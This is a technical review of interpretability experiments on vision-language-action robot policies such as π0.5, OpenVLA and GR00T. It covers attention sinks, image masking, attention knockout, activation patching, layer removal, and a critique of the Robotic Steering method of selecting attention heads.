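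How much a changed instruction shifts attention also depends on when the change occurs. *DeRail* (2026), a study of instructions that change partway through a task, found that the same change redistributed attention in the third-person camera view 46.1 percent less at step 24 than at the start. A head tested only mid-task could therefore seem not to respond to the instruction even though it had responded earlier.

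### Sinks, small values and averages

Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In language models, much of this attention goes to the first token. Vig calls it null attention in maps of GPT-2, and a token that collects it is usually called an attention sink. Zheng, Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first token received over 30 percent of attention, on average, in more than 90 percent of the heads of several language models.

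Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, looked for attention sinks in the action expert of one π0.5 checkpoint on five household tasks in the simulator RoboCasa. The marker at the start of the input received more attention than all image tokens or all instruction tokens in 12 of 18 layers. In the second layer, it received 78 percent of the attention, compared with 11 percent for the instruction tokens and 1 percent for the image tokens.

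A sink can distort a modality score. Suppose one of the 20 instruction tokens in the worked example is a start marker and receives 30 of the 35 percent of attention that the head gives to language. The 19 real words then receive only 5 percent, or about 1.4 times chance, so most of the head's apparent attention to language goes to the sink. Such markers should have their own group.

In the same layer, the marker's value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with median lengths of 6.19 for instruction tokens and 12.50 for image tokens. Multiplying attention by length gives roughly 0.57 for the marker, 0.69 for the instruction and 0.15 for images. By this crude measure, the instruction contributes slightly more than the marker, although it receives a seventh of the attention. The measure gives only an upper limit on each group's contribution, because value vectors that point in different directions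 partly cancel.

A small value can still affect the robot's behaviour. When Zheng and colleagues set the marker's value to zero in every layer, the robot's actions changed considerably, and success rose from 107 to 140 of 250 episodes. A second run gave a smaller gain of six percentage points. Replacing the value with one from a different observation had almost no effect. The marker seems to add a nearly constant contribution to the policy's computation that holds no information about the scene. The researchers do not settle why success improved, and they claim the improvement only for this checkpoint.

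The researchers also examined the first and last of the 50 action tokens, which *VLA Knows Its Limits* had named "radial action sinks" because of the attention they attract. Together the two tokens received 5.4 percent of the attention within the action chunk, whereas uniform attention would have given them 4.0 percent. The excess came from the way the model encodes position. It vanished in the first layer when the researchers removed the position encoding, and it moved to other tokens when they shifted the positions.

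Zeroing the values of the two end tokens changed success by less than three points, and replacing them with values from other observations lowered it by three to seven points. The same replacement for the third and fourth action tokens lowered success by 28 points. Part of this gap may arise because the robot executes the part of the plan that contains the third and fourth tokens, but not the part that contains the last one. Even so, the extra attention on the end tokens was a poor indicator of which tokens' values mattered.

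Averaging over heads causes a different problem because it can hide specialisation. If one head in a layer puts 80 percent of its attention on a mug and the other seven put 2 percent there, the layer's average is about 12 percent, the same as if every head put about 12 percent there. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Prune*, average over heads and queries to decide which image tokens a policy can discard to run faster. They find that concentration changes with depth similarly across tasks. Averaging suits their purpose, but this finding is compatible with any degree of specialisation among the heads.

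Heads in the same policy can differ widely in where they attend. *Action QFormer* (2026) shows attention maps for four heads of a baseline model. After training on actions, two of the heads drift towards irrelevant parts of the image, while the other two stay near the target. The paper presents these maps as examples of variety and states that it draws no general conclusion about specialisation from them.

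### Do attention weights explain what the robot does?

Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in work on text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They could also construct very different weights for the same sentence that left the prediction nearly unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights fit the same output, neither can be the reason for it. Vig (2019) still recommended attention maps for studying models but accepted that they may be of limited use in explaining individual predictions.

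Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each sentence, not from a trained model. A model learns its attention together with its other parameters, so its attention weights are not interchangeable with arbitrary ones. They also pointed out that some of the tasks hardly needed attention, since models with uniform weights did about as well. Such tasks can't show whether attention explains anything. Whether an attention map counts as an explanation also depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or the only possible one.

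Zheng and colleagues ran something close to the uniform test in a robot policy. When they made each action token divide its attention to the 50 action tokens equally in every layer, success on three tasks fell from 39 to 4 percent. When they instead gave each head a fixed pattern based only on the distance between tokens, the same in every scene, success was 43 percent. On these tasks, the policy needed uneven attention, but the attention did not have to change with the scene. On two other tasks, however, the fixed pattern lowered success from 57 to 35 of 100 episodes.

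Attention to the instruction can also persist after the instruction has stopped affecting the robot's actions. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) tracks how much a new instruction would change the actions of π0 and π0.5 during an episode. That influence collapses after the first few movements, while the attention mass on the instruction stays between 0.92 and 1.20 times its starting value. The monitor of instruction-reading heads described earlier could miss this failure if it tracked only attention mass.

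The evidence that attention tracks behaviour is mixed. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object and blocked, one at a time, routes by which the instruction reaches π0.5's actions. When image tokens could not attend to the instruction, the action tokens' attention to the object fell by about half, and the number of episodes in which the gripper closed on it fell from 29 of 200 to zero. When action tokens could not attend to the instruction directly, the gripper closed on the object 64 times, more than twice the original 29, but attention to the object rose by only 4 percent, so average attention alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. Both attention figures are averages over heads, and a few heads may have changed more.

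## Testing reliance on vision, language and body state

Testing whether a policy relies on its cameras, its instruction or its joint angles requires disturbing one of these inputs and observing what the robot does. Covering or replacing an input shows whether the policy as a whole depends on it. Blocking attention between groups of tokens, or copying activations from one run into another, can trace that dependence to a path between tokens or to a layer. Removing whole layers shows how much of the network the policy can learn to do without.

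### Covering parts of the image

*VLA-Trace* covered parts of the camera images while policies worked through four LIBERO suites. The Goal suite has ten different tasks in one scene, the Object suite varies the object to pick up, the Spatial suite varies its position, and LIBERO-10 contains the long tasks. The policies tested were π0.5, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once as continuous numbers. The first row gives average success in percent with nothing covered, and the other rows give the percentage points lost.

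| | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 86.6 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Target objects, in background colour | −76.5 | −60.3 | −47.8 |
| Target objects, in black | −45.9 | −47.3 | −16.3 |
| Whole robot, in background colour | −56.3 | −18.4 | −69.4 |
| Whole robot, in black | −14.5 | −8.8 | −66.0 |
| Gripper, in background colour | −52.9 | −3.1 | −52.3 |
| Gripper, in black | −6.7 | −1.6 | −8.7 |

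The masking colour matters as much as the region masked. Painting the gripper black or in the background colour hides the same pixels, but black leaves a silhouette. π0.5 lost 7 points with the silhouette and 53 without it, so it relies much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance. A black shape looks no more natural than a patch of background, so the odd look of an edited image can't explain most of the 53-point loss.

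OpenVLA failed almost every time without a normal view of the whole robot, even when a silhouette remained. It receives no joint angles, so the image is its only source of information about its own arm. The missing joint angles can't fully explain the failures, because the π0.5 in this experiment did not receive joint angles as tokens either, though it did have a wrist camera, which OpenVLA lacks.

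X-VLA, a smaller policy with 0.9 billion parameters, completed 94 percent of Object episodes with the target covered with the background colour, compared with 99 percent normally. Presumably the rest of the scene or the policy's training guided the reach. On the long tasks, the same mask cut its success rate from 96 to 46 percent.

The target changes partway through those tasks. To follow the shift of attention from the stove to the moka pot described earlier, the researchers split each LIBERO-10 episode at its midpoint. For each half, they measured how much each object overlapped with the tenth of image patches that received the most attention from π0.5's action tokens. The overlap moved from the first subgoal's object to the second's. The robot and the objects together kept a similar share of image attention, 61 percent in the first half and 58 percent in the second. The midpoint is only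 a rough proxy for the end of the first subgoal. The measurement also doesn't separate heads, so it can't show whether one head followed the current target or whether separate heads attended to stoves and pots.

### Removing the instruction

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran policies with an empty instruction. The table gives success rates (%) with the correct instruction and then with an empty one.

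| Suite | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92.6 → 5.8 | 98 → 12 | 94 → 10 |
| Object | 91.0 → 31.6 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 60 |
| Spatial | 91.0 → 55.0 | 92 → 58 | 98 → 48 |

All three policies needed the instruction most in the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. OpenVLA-OFT barely needed it in the Object suite, so removing its heads there would probably not reveal any language heads. The Goal suite is a much better place to look for language heads.

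Reliance on the instruction also varies between checkpoints of the same model. One checkpoint of SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter model, completed 89 percent of Object episodes with an instruction and none of 500 without one. For another checkpoint, trained for the simulated benchmark MetaWorld, removing the instruction reduced success on the benchmark's easiest tasks only from 85 to 82 percent. The first checkpoint's total failure may partly be a reaction to unfamiliar input, since it also failed all 12 episodes with empty, one-token or irrelevant prompts.

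A policy can need an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Yet a simple classifier trained on the late layers of each language-capable model identified the type of prompt more than 99 percent of the time, so those layers contained information that the robot often didn't act on.

### Blocking one route at a time

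An empty instruction affects every layer that reads words. *VLA-Trace* uses a more selective method called attention knockout, which leaves the inputs unchanged and stops one group of tokens from attending to another:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity gives token $j$ zero weight when token $i$ reads, and $M_{ij} = 0$ changes nothing. The researchers applied such masks to every layer of π0.5 and ran 200 episodes per suite. These are the success rates in percent:

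| Blocked attention | Goal | Object | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Actions to images | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions to instruction words | 97.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 86.0 |
| Actions to all text | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
| Between images and text | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0 |
| Between images and text, and actions to all text | 10.5 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 |

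π0.5's action tokens must read the image tokens, but they hardly need to read the instruction words themselves. The image tokens have already read the words and pass on what matters. This agrees with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which blocking the direct route from words to actions did not stop the robot from grasping the requested object.

Blocking all text lowered success on LIBERO-10, mostly because it also blocked two tokens that carry no instruction, the start marker and a line break. Blocking only these two lowered success to 57.5 percent. Counting them as language would have made the policy look much more dependent on its instruction.

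In the last row of the table, the instruction cannot affect the actions. Success then falls most in Goal, followed by Object, Spatial and LIBERO-10. The empty instruction, which left π0.5 at 56.6 percent on LIBERO-10, produced the same order. Two different methods in separate experiments therefore give the same result about which suites require language most.

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between images and text reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct route from text to actions as well raised it to 71.5 percent. The drop to zero therefore overstates how much these tasks depend on the exchange between images and text. Words processed without the image may mislead the policy, which would then do better when its action tokens can't read them. A failure after a knockout can therefore mean that the robot received corrupted information rather than too little.

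OpenVLA seems to show the opposite pattern. It failed every episode when its action tokens could not attend to text, but completed 1 to 44 percent of episodes, depending on the suite, when they could not attend to images. This doesn't show that language matters more to OpenVLA than vision, because the text comes after the image in its single stream of tokens, so the text tokens already contain visual information by the time the model generates an action. The blocked text also included the fixed wording around every instruction.

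The researchers also applied the masks one layer at a time. On LIBERO-10, blocking π0.5's action tokens from attending to images at the most vulnerable layer alone cut success to 4 percent, while blocking text at any single layer had little effect. OpenVLA was vulnerable across a broader range of layers. π0.5's narrow range of vulnerable layers is a promising place to look for important heads, but the mask affects every head in a layer at once, so it can't identify which ones matter.

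### Copying activations from one task to another

Activation patching copies some of a network's activations from one run into another. If the second run then behaves more like the first, the copied activations hold information that affects behaviour.

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations as it completed task A in scene A, then placed it in scene B with the instruction for task B. At every timestep, they replaced the activations of all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert with those recorded during task A. They report that π0.5 reproduced task A's trajectory in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6 percent. However, they formally define the first rate as the share of timesteps, not episodes, in which the commanded movement was more similar to A's than to B's, excluding near ties.

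As a control, the researchers injected random vectors of the same length. The movement was then closer to A's in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, which is about chance, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. The equivalent rate was 99.8 percent for X-VLA and 96.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, although X-VLA's figure excludes the 60 percent of timesteps that were near ties. It was much lower for SmolVLA (52.1 percent) and for GR00T N1.5 (57.0 percent), an earlier version of the GR00T model described above.

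The researchers repeated the test on a real UR10e arm. They first fine-tuned π0.5 on seven table-top tasks, which it then completed 76 percent of the time. One task was to put a soft toy into a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one.

| Injected activations | Blocks recorded, toy requested | Toy recorded, blocks requested |
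|---|---|---|
| From the recorded task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Random, same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |

They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. With the injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and closed on nothing or on whichever block was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. In their account, the scene determines which program runs, and the instruction matters only when the scene allows more than one task. The injection results support this less strongly than they appear to. The paper seems to count layers from 0, so layers 16 and 17 would be the last two of the expert's 18, with little after them except the step that turns each action token into a movement. Overwriting them is therefore close to sending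 the arm its commands from task A, which would take it to the old position however the policy represents objects. Without the injection, the same policy went to the displaced object.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the scene from that of the instruction, because tasks A and B differ in both and the injection overwrites both effects. The trials with an empty instruction are better evidence, and they show that π0.5 often relies on the scene when the scene makes the task clear.

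Injecting activations from one task into different parts of a policy while it performs another gives some information about what each part does. In SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues found that this redirected the movement in 78.6 percent of cases when they targeted the action expert and 25.6 percent when they targeted the vision-language part. Injections into the action expert typically sent the arm to the wrong place, while those into the vision-language part made it stall. They infer that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement.

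### Changing only the instruction

Testing whether a policy relies on language requires two runs that differ only in the instruction. Grant and colleagues came close to this with π0.5. They recorded the backbone's activations while the policy had the correct instruction, then injected them while it performed the same task with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6 to 80 percent in the Goal suite and from 22 to 70 percent in the Object suite, with 50 episodes per suite. The researchers present this as evidence for the power of the visual pathway. But the backbone processes words as well as images, and the policy had failed because the instruction was missing, so the injection probably restored the instruction's contribution.

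Even this comparison becomes harder to interpret as an episode goes on, because a robot without an instruction soon moves differently and its cameras record different images. The activations copied from the successful run then supply information about that run's images as well as its instruction. Another experiment in the same study reduces this problem by editing the backbone only at the positions of the instruction tokens. In four of five architectures, this edit made the policy pursue the right goal without an instruction, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway.

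Wulff and Cangelosi avoid the drift altogether by using recorded observations. Their October 2026 study takes 10,000 timesteps from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changes the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a more general term, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that isn't there, and deleting everything. They then restore the activations of the correct instruction at one layer $\ell$ of the action expert and measure

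$$\Delta_\ell = E_{\text{restored at } \ell} - E_{\text{changed}}$$

where $E$ is the error in the predicted movement relative to the demonstration. The second term is the error with the changed instruction, and the first is the error after the restoration. Because this requires a separate run for every layer, they first estimate the effects with a faster method called attribution patching:

$$\Delta_\ell \approx \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_\ell} \cdot (a^{*}_\ell - a_\ell)$$

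$a_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads with the changed instruction, and $a^{*}_\ell$ is their combined output with the correct instruction. The formula treats the error as a linear function of the activations, so a single backward pass is enough for all layers.

By this estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effect on the early layers of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as a synonym, even though it made the task impossible. The effects in GR00T were strongest in the first third of its 32 layers. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and again after layer 12.

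The attribution patching estimate is reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5. On a selection of layers, its correlation with the results of actual patching was 0.946 in GR00T and 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions, it gave slightly positive effects in four π0.5 layers where actual patching gave strongly negative ones. A ranking of π0.5's layers or heads based on attribution patching alone could therefore be badly wrong.

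The study ran no robot episodes, and it always compared predictions with the original demonstration. Its results show that the instruction influences the predicted movement and identify where that influence enters the action expert. They don't show whether a policy told "right" instead of "left" would go to the right.

### Removing whole layers

In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) remove entire transformer blocks from a policy, fine-tune what is left and then measure closed-loop success. Each block is one layer, with its attention heads and feed-forward part. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO, where the intact model reached 91.7 percent success after fine-tuning.

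| Blocks kept | Vision encoder | Language-model backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80.8 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| First and last only | 62.4 | 91.0 | 26.2 |

π0.5 can therefore lose 16 of its 18 backbone blocks at almost no cost on this benchmark, while the same cut to the action expert is disastrous. Sun and colleagues describe the backbone as the language component and suggest that standard benchmarks, with their short instructions built from templates, may require little understanding of language.

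However, the backbone also processes all image tokens, which greatly outnumber the words. For π0.5, the researchers also kept the key and value projections of the blocks they removed, so the action expert could still attend to images and words at every depth. The policy could do without most of the further processing of both, so the result doesn't measure its reliance on language.

During fine-tuning, the remaining blocks can learn to do the work of the missing ones, so good performance afterwards shows that a block is replaceable, but the intact policy may still have used it. When Grant and colleagues set the output of any single layer of X-VLA to zero without retraining, success fell to zero in every suite. Their intervention also removed more information, because zeroing a layer's full output erases everything the earlier layers computed, whereas Sun and colleagues let activations pass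 unchanged through the gap. Neither result shows which modality a layer serves.

In a variant that tests heads more directly, Sun and colleagues removed only the attention part from half of the backbone's layers, which takes out 72 of π0.5's 144 backbone heads. After fine-tuning, success was again between 93.3 and 94.1 percent. At least half of the heads are therefore replaceable on LIBERO, including any in those layers that had specialised in one modality. After the same treatment, OpenVLA-OFT reached 91.9 percent, compared with 95.0 percent for the intact model.

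The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real arm that sorted soft parcels. With 60 grasps per condition, the full model succeeded 63 percent of the time in one layout and 75 percent in another. It scored 65 and 72 percent with half the backbone blocks, and 55 and 67 percent with only two blocks. These differences could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about six points. Under green light, the version with two blocks succeeded in 35 percent of 20 grasps. The removed layers may have helped the policy cope with unfamiliar conditions, which tests under normal conditions would not show.

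### Early and late layers

In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how the role of vision changes from layer to layer. They took 1,500 trajectories from the BridgeV2 dataset and located the robot arm, the object and the area between them in each image. They then set the image tokens for these regions to zero at one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers and measured the error in the predicted movement. In OpenVLA, π0 and a policy they built, masking the tokens in early layers raised the error considerably, but in the deepest layers even masking all of them made little difference.

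Luo and colleagues conclude that deep layers use too little task-relevant visual information. Their model feeds fresh image features into those layers, and it outperformed earlier policies by 9.0 percent in simulation.

Their masking result has at least two other explanations. By the deep layers, other tokens may already have copied the information they need from the masked ones, in which case the policy is still using it. Erasing a token early also removes it from more of the later computations than erasing it near the end, so the effect would tend to shrink with depth even if every layer read images equally. The knockout in *VLA-Trace* compares layers more fairly because it blocks reading at a chosen depth and leaves the image tokens intact for later layers.

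### What this means for single heads

Much of the division between modalities in these policies is built in, through separate weights in π0 and masks in GR00T N1.7. If a backbone encodes goals and an action expert encodes movements, that partly reflects the architecture. Evidence of learned specialisation has to come from heads that can attend to the same tokens, such as the eight heads in one layer of π0.5's action expert.

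The interventions above act on inputs, routes, layers or blocks, and none of them tests a single head's reliance on one modality. The layer results do not settle the matter indirectly either. The attention output that Wulff and Cangelosi patch is a sum over heads,

$$a_\ell = \sum_h O_h z_h$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $O_h$ its slice of the output projection. A large effect at a layer could come from one head or from all of them. A small one could hide two heads with strong but opposite effects. Because attribution patching is linear, its estimate for a layer splits exactly into one term per head, which would make a head-by-head map of GR00T cheap to compute. For π0.5, where the estimate fails, an experimenter would have to patch each head separately.

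Existing tools also allow a closed-loop test. An experimenter could apply the mask $M$ to just one head, so that it can't read images but the others still can, then repeat the test with words. At 200 episodes per head, testing all 144 heads of π0.5's action expert for one modality in one suite would take 28,800 episodes. Starting with the eight heads in the layer where blocking images hurts performance most would take 1,600.

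Body state is the least tested of the three inputs. Covering the robot in the image removes visual evidence of the arm's position, but none of these experiments changes the joint angles alone. An experimenter could replace the joint angles with those from another moment and keep the images and instruction unchanged.

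## Scoring heads for a task and comparing tasks

Testing heads one at a time takes thousands of episodes. Robotic Steering, a method developed for π0 and π0.5, instead scores every head from a few recorded demonstrations. It measures how well each head's output predicts the human operator's next action, then retrains only the 20 heads that predict best. Mitra and colleagues released the work in 2025 and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2026.

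The method lists 20 heads for each task, so it can also be used to compare tasks. If heads specialise by task, the lists for two different tasks should differ more than two lists for the same task.

### Predicting the next action

An operator with a virtual-reality headset first demonstrates the task, typically 20 times. The policy processes the recordings, and for every timestep the researchers store each head's output at one chosen token. The output of head $h$ at timestep $t$ is $z_t^{(h)}$, and the operator's action is $u_t$, which consists of seven joint velocities and a gripper position.

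For each timestep, the researchers search the other demonstrations for the $k$ timesteps at which the head's output was most similar. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}_h(t,s) = \frac{z_t^{(h)} \cdot z_s^{(h)}}{\lVert z_t^{(h)}\rVert\,\lVert z_s^{(h)}\rVert}$$

The average of the operator's actions at those timesteps, $N_h(t)$, serves as the prediction. The head's score is its mean squared error over all $T$ timesteps:

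$$\hat{u}_t^{(h)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s \in N_h(t)} u_s, \qquad E_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert u_t - \hat{u}_t^{(h)}\rVert^2$$

The researchers select the 20 heads with the lowest error out of 144. For each task, they try values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 for $k$ and keep the one whose 20 heads give the lowest error.

Suppose the gripper is hovering over a marker, about to descend. If the head's output here resembles its output at the same stage of other demonstrations, its nearest neighbours all have downward actions and the prediction is good. If the output depends mainly on the shadows on the table, the neighbours come from all stages of the task and their average action is a poor prediction.

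A low error supports only a narrow version of the information claim. It shows that a head's output varies with the action during a task, but not that the output differs between tasks or that the policy uses it. A head that tracks the arm's position will probably score well on almost any task, because demonstrations of the same task pass through similar positions and continue from them in similar ways.

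Heads that respond to the instruction have the opposite problem. If all the demonstrations share one instruction, a head that responds only to the instruction gives the same output at every timestep. Its nearest neighbours are then arbitrary, and its prediction is close to the average action. The score would therefore rank such a head near the bottom, although Mitra and colleagues describe the selected heads as matching a task's linguistic requirements as well as its visual and physical ones.

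The lists could also differ between tasks because the tasks involve different actions. When the robot puts a marker into a mug, the gripper closes and later opens. If the gripper command varies much more than the joint velocities, the error mostly reflects how well a head predicts the gripper command. Pressing a button doesn't require the gripper to open or close, so the error mostly reflects how well a head predicts the joint velocities. Scoring the gripper command and the joint velocities separately would show how much this affects the lists.

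### Which heads do the scores describe?

The researchers compared two tokens at which to record the heads: the last token of the prefix, which contains the images and the instruction, and the first token of the suffix. The suffix starts with the joint-angle token in π0 and with the first action token in π0.5. At each token they computed the coefficient of variation of the heads' scores, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In π0 it was 0.04 at the prefix token and 0.12 at the suffix token, and in π0.5 it was 0.05 and 0.47. They chose the suffix token because the heads differed more there.

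A larger spread makes the heads easier to rank, but the ranking may still be wrong because noise also increases the spread. In π0.5, the first action token starts as random noise, so some of the spread could come from that.

The choice of token also makes it unclear whether Robotic Steering retrains the same heads it scores. In the published design of both models, suffix tokens pass through the action expert, so outputs recorded at those tokens should come from the expert's heads. But Robotic Steering freezes the action expert and retrains heads in the backbone. The expert and the backbone each have 18 layers of eight heads, so a label such as "layer 12, head 3" could refer to a head in either.

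If the implementation follows that design, the scores describe one set of heads and the training changes another. A head in one set would have no special connection to the head with the same label in the other, because the eight backbone heads in a layer share their keys and values. In the WAMs that Zhu and colleagues study, by contrast, the architecture pairs each action head with the video head of the same label, so it makes sense to use one to choose the other.

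In that case, comparing the lists between tasks would still be informative, but about the action expert. The fine-tuning results would be little evidence of whether the method selected the right heads, because the choice of backbone heads would be close to arbitrary. The code, announced on the project page for early 2026, would show which heads the method scores.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

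Mitra and colleagues report that the lists of heads for different tasks overlap by 5 to 74 percent. They also selected heads five times for one task, putting a marker into a mug, using a different set of demonstrations each time. Those lists overlap by 54 to 82 percent.

These figures can't be shares of 20 heads, which would all be multiples of five. They do match the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists, $m$, by the number on at least one of them:

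$$J = \frac{m}{40 - m}$$

The index is 54 percent when two tasks share 14 heads, 74 percent when they share 17, and 82 percent when they share 18. On this reading, the two least similar tasks, with an index of 5 percent, share two heads.

The next step is to work out how many heads two unrelated lists would share. If both contain 20 heads drawn at random from 144, they share $20 \times 20/144$, or about 2.8 heads, on average. That is 14 percent of each list. The probability of sharing exactly $m$ heads is

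$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{20}{m}\binom{124}{20-m}}{\binom{144}{20}}$$

Two random lists share at most one head about 19 percent of the time and at most two about 45 percent. The last column of the table rescales the number of shared heads so that the overlap expected by chance scores 0 and identical lists score 1.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Shared heads | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random lists, on average | 8% | 2.8 | 0 |
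| Least similar pair of tasks | 5% | 2 | −0.05 |
| Marker into mug, and cube into bowl | 74% | 17 | 0.83 |
| Marker into mug, selected twice (lowest) | 54% | 14 | 0.65 |
| Marker into mug, selected twice (highest) | 82% | 18 | 0.88 |

The 20-head lists for putting a marker into a mug and putting a green cube into a red bowl share 17 heads. Two lists for the marker task alone share 14 to 18, so this measure gives no evidence that π0 or π0.5 uses different heads for the two tasks. However, Mitra and colleagues use this pair to illustrate specialisation in the main text of their paper, where they write that "different tasks activate distinct sets of heads".

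The researchers used the same pair in an experiment on learning two tasks together. In one version, they selected a single list of 20 heads for both tasks. In the other, which they call non-overlapping, they selected 20 heads for each task independently. But independent lists that share 17 heads contain only 23 different heads, so unless the researchers replaced the shared heads, the two versions trained almost the same part of the network.

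The least similar pair is harder to interpret. Sharing two heads is what chance would produce, and if the reported 5 percent did mean one head in 20, that would be unremarkable too. The two tasks may rely on unrelated heads, or one of the lists may be mostly noise, since a noisy list overlaps with any other at chance level. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how repeatable the lists are, and the repeatability figures cover only the marker task.

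If the lists for the least similar tasks turned out to be equally repeatable, that would mean no common core of heads predicts the action best in every task. In the text-only test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, any two tasks shared more than half of their top heads, when chance would give 30 percent. An easy way to check repeatability would be to select heads twice for a second robot task, using separate demonstrations.

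Chance can't explain the 17 heads shared by the most similar pair of tasks, so the overlap does depend on the tasks. Mitra and colleagues attribute it to the tasks' semantic similarity. But the marker and cube tasks also require nearly the same movement, since in both the robot grasps a small object, lifts it and releases it into a container. The objects differ, so the shared heads probably aren't specific to markers or cubes. They may serve this kind of movement in general, or just be the heads that best predict when the gripper opens.

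#### How repeatable are the lists?

The five sets for the marker task were the full 40 demonstrations that the researchers had recorded, the first 20, the last 20 and two random samples of 20. Only the first 20 and the last 20 have no demonstrations in common. The full set contains all the others, and its list agreed best with the other lists, at 60 to 82 percent. Shared demonstrations raise agreement, so agreement between lists from entirely separate demonstrations is probably near the bottom of the range.

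With 40 heads per list instead of 20, the overlap for the marker task rises to 74–90 percent. Mitra and colleagues explain that heads ranked around 15th to 25th have similar scores, so small changes in the data move them across the cutoff at 20. Longer lists also overlap more by chance, and two random lists of 40 would share about 11 heads. After the same rescaling, agreement still rises from 0.65–0.88 to 0.79–0.93, which supports their explanation.

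Zhu and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this check on two WAMs. They split their recorded episodes at random into five separate subsets and compared the head lists from two subsets, repeating this 200 times. They selected 24 heads that depend on the place of the next grasp or release, and 48 whose attention follows movement between video frames. By chance, two lists drawn from the 720 heads would share fewer than one head of the first kind and about three of the second, but the actual overlap was far larger for both. One episode per task gave a stable list of motion heads, while the grasp-and-release list became more stable with more episodes. However, each list covers all tasks together, so the check doesn't measure differences between tasks.

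In both models, the selected heads lie mostly in the middle layers. This clustering also complicates the chance level for Robotic Steering, because the figure of 2.8 shared heads assumes that every head is equally likely to make the list. If the score selected heads only from the same nine layers for every task, two otherwise unrelated lists would both be drawn from the 72 heads in those layers and would share 5.6 on average. A comparison between tasks should therefore draw its random lists from the same layers as the real ones.

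### Classifying tasks from head outputs

Before settling on nearest neighbours, Mitra and colleagues tried to find task heads more directly by asking which heads distinguish the target task from others. They took 20 episodes of the target task and 20 of other tasks, and for each head they averaged the outputs within each group to get two reference vectors, $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$. They then scored the head by how much closer its outputs were to the right reference than to the wrong one:

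$$S_h = \sum_i y_i\left[\text{sim}(z_i^{(h)}, c_h^{+}) - \text{sim}(z_i^{(h)}, c_h^{-})\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ for samples of the target task and $-1$ for the others. Each head in a chosen group casts one vote for the nearer reference, and the majority vote determines the sample's class. The voting margin is the number of correct votes minus the number of incorrect ones. The last column gives the share of individual votes that were correct, calculated from the margin.

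| Heads that vote | Accuracy | Voting margin | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 86.75% | 9.13 of 20 | 73% |
| Random 20 | 82.5% | 6.75 of 20 | 67% |
| Worst 20 | 81.25% | 6.57 of 20 | 66% |
| All 144 | 83.5% | 45.62 of 144 | 66% |

The best 20 heads beat random heads by about four percentage points and beat the worst 20 by less than six. The ranking also fails to identify bad heads, since the bottom 20 vote correctly about as often as the average head. They should do clearly worse if the scores measured a stable property of each head.

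The researchers conclude that task information is spread over most heads, so they dropped this selection method. Their conclusion fits the earlier point that task information is easy to find.

This result is consistent with the low overlap between some tasks because the two scores measure different things. Almost every head's output may indicate which task the robot is doing, while only some heads' outputs closely track its movement from moment to moment.

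### Retraining the selected heads on a real arm

The practical test is whether retraining the selected heads gives a better policy. Mitra and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0.5 for a Franka arm and ran 40 trials per task, one for each cell of a grid on the table. In the main comparison, they set Robotic Steering against standard LoRA. They also compared the two approaches with full fine-tuning, where the trained weights change freely instead of through a low-rank correction. These are results for π0.5, in percent of trials completed:

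| Test | Standard | Robotic Steering |
|---|---|---|
| **LoRA** | | |
| Marker into mug | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Marker into mug, light from one side | 25 | 47.5 |
| Marker into mug, altered mug and marker | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Marker into mug, extra objects on the table | 30 | 40 |
| Picking up a mug, after training on two other tasks | 42.5 | 65 |
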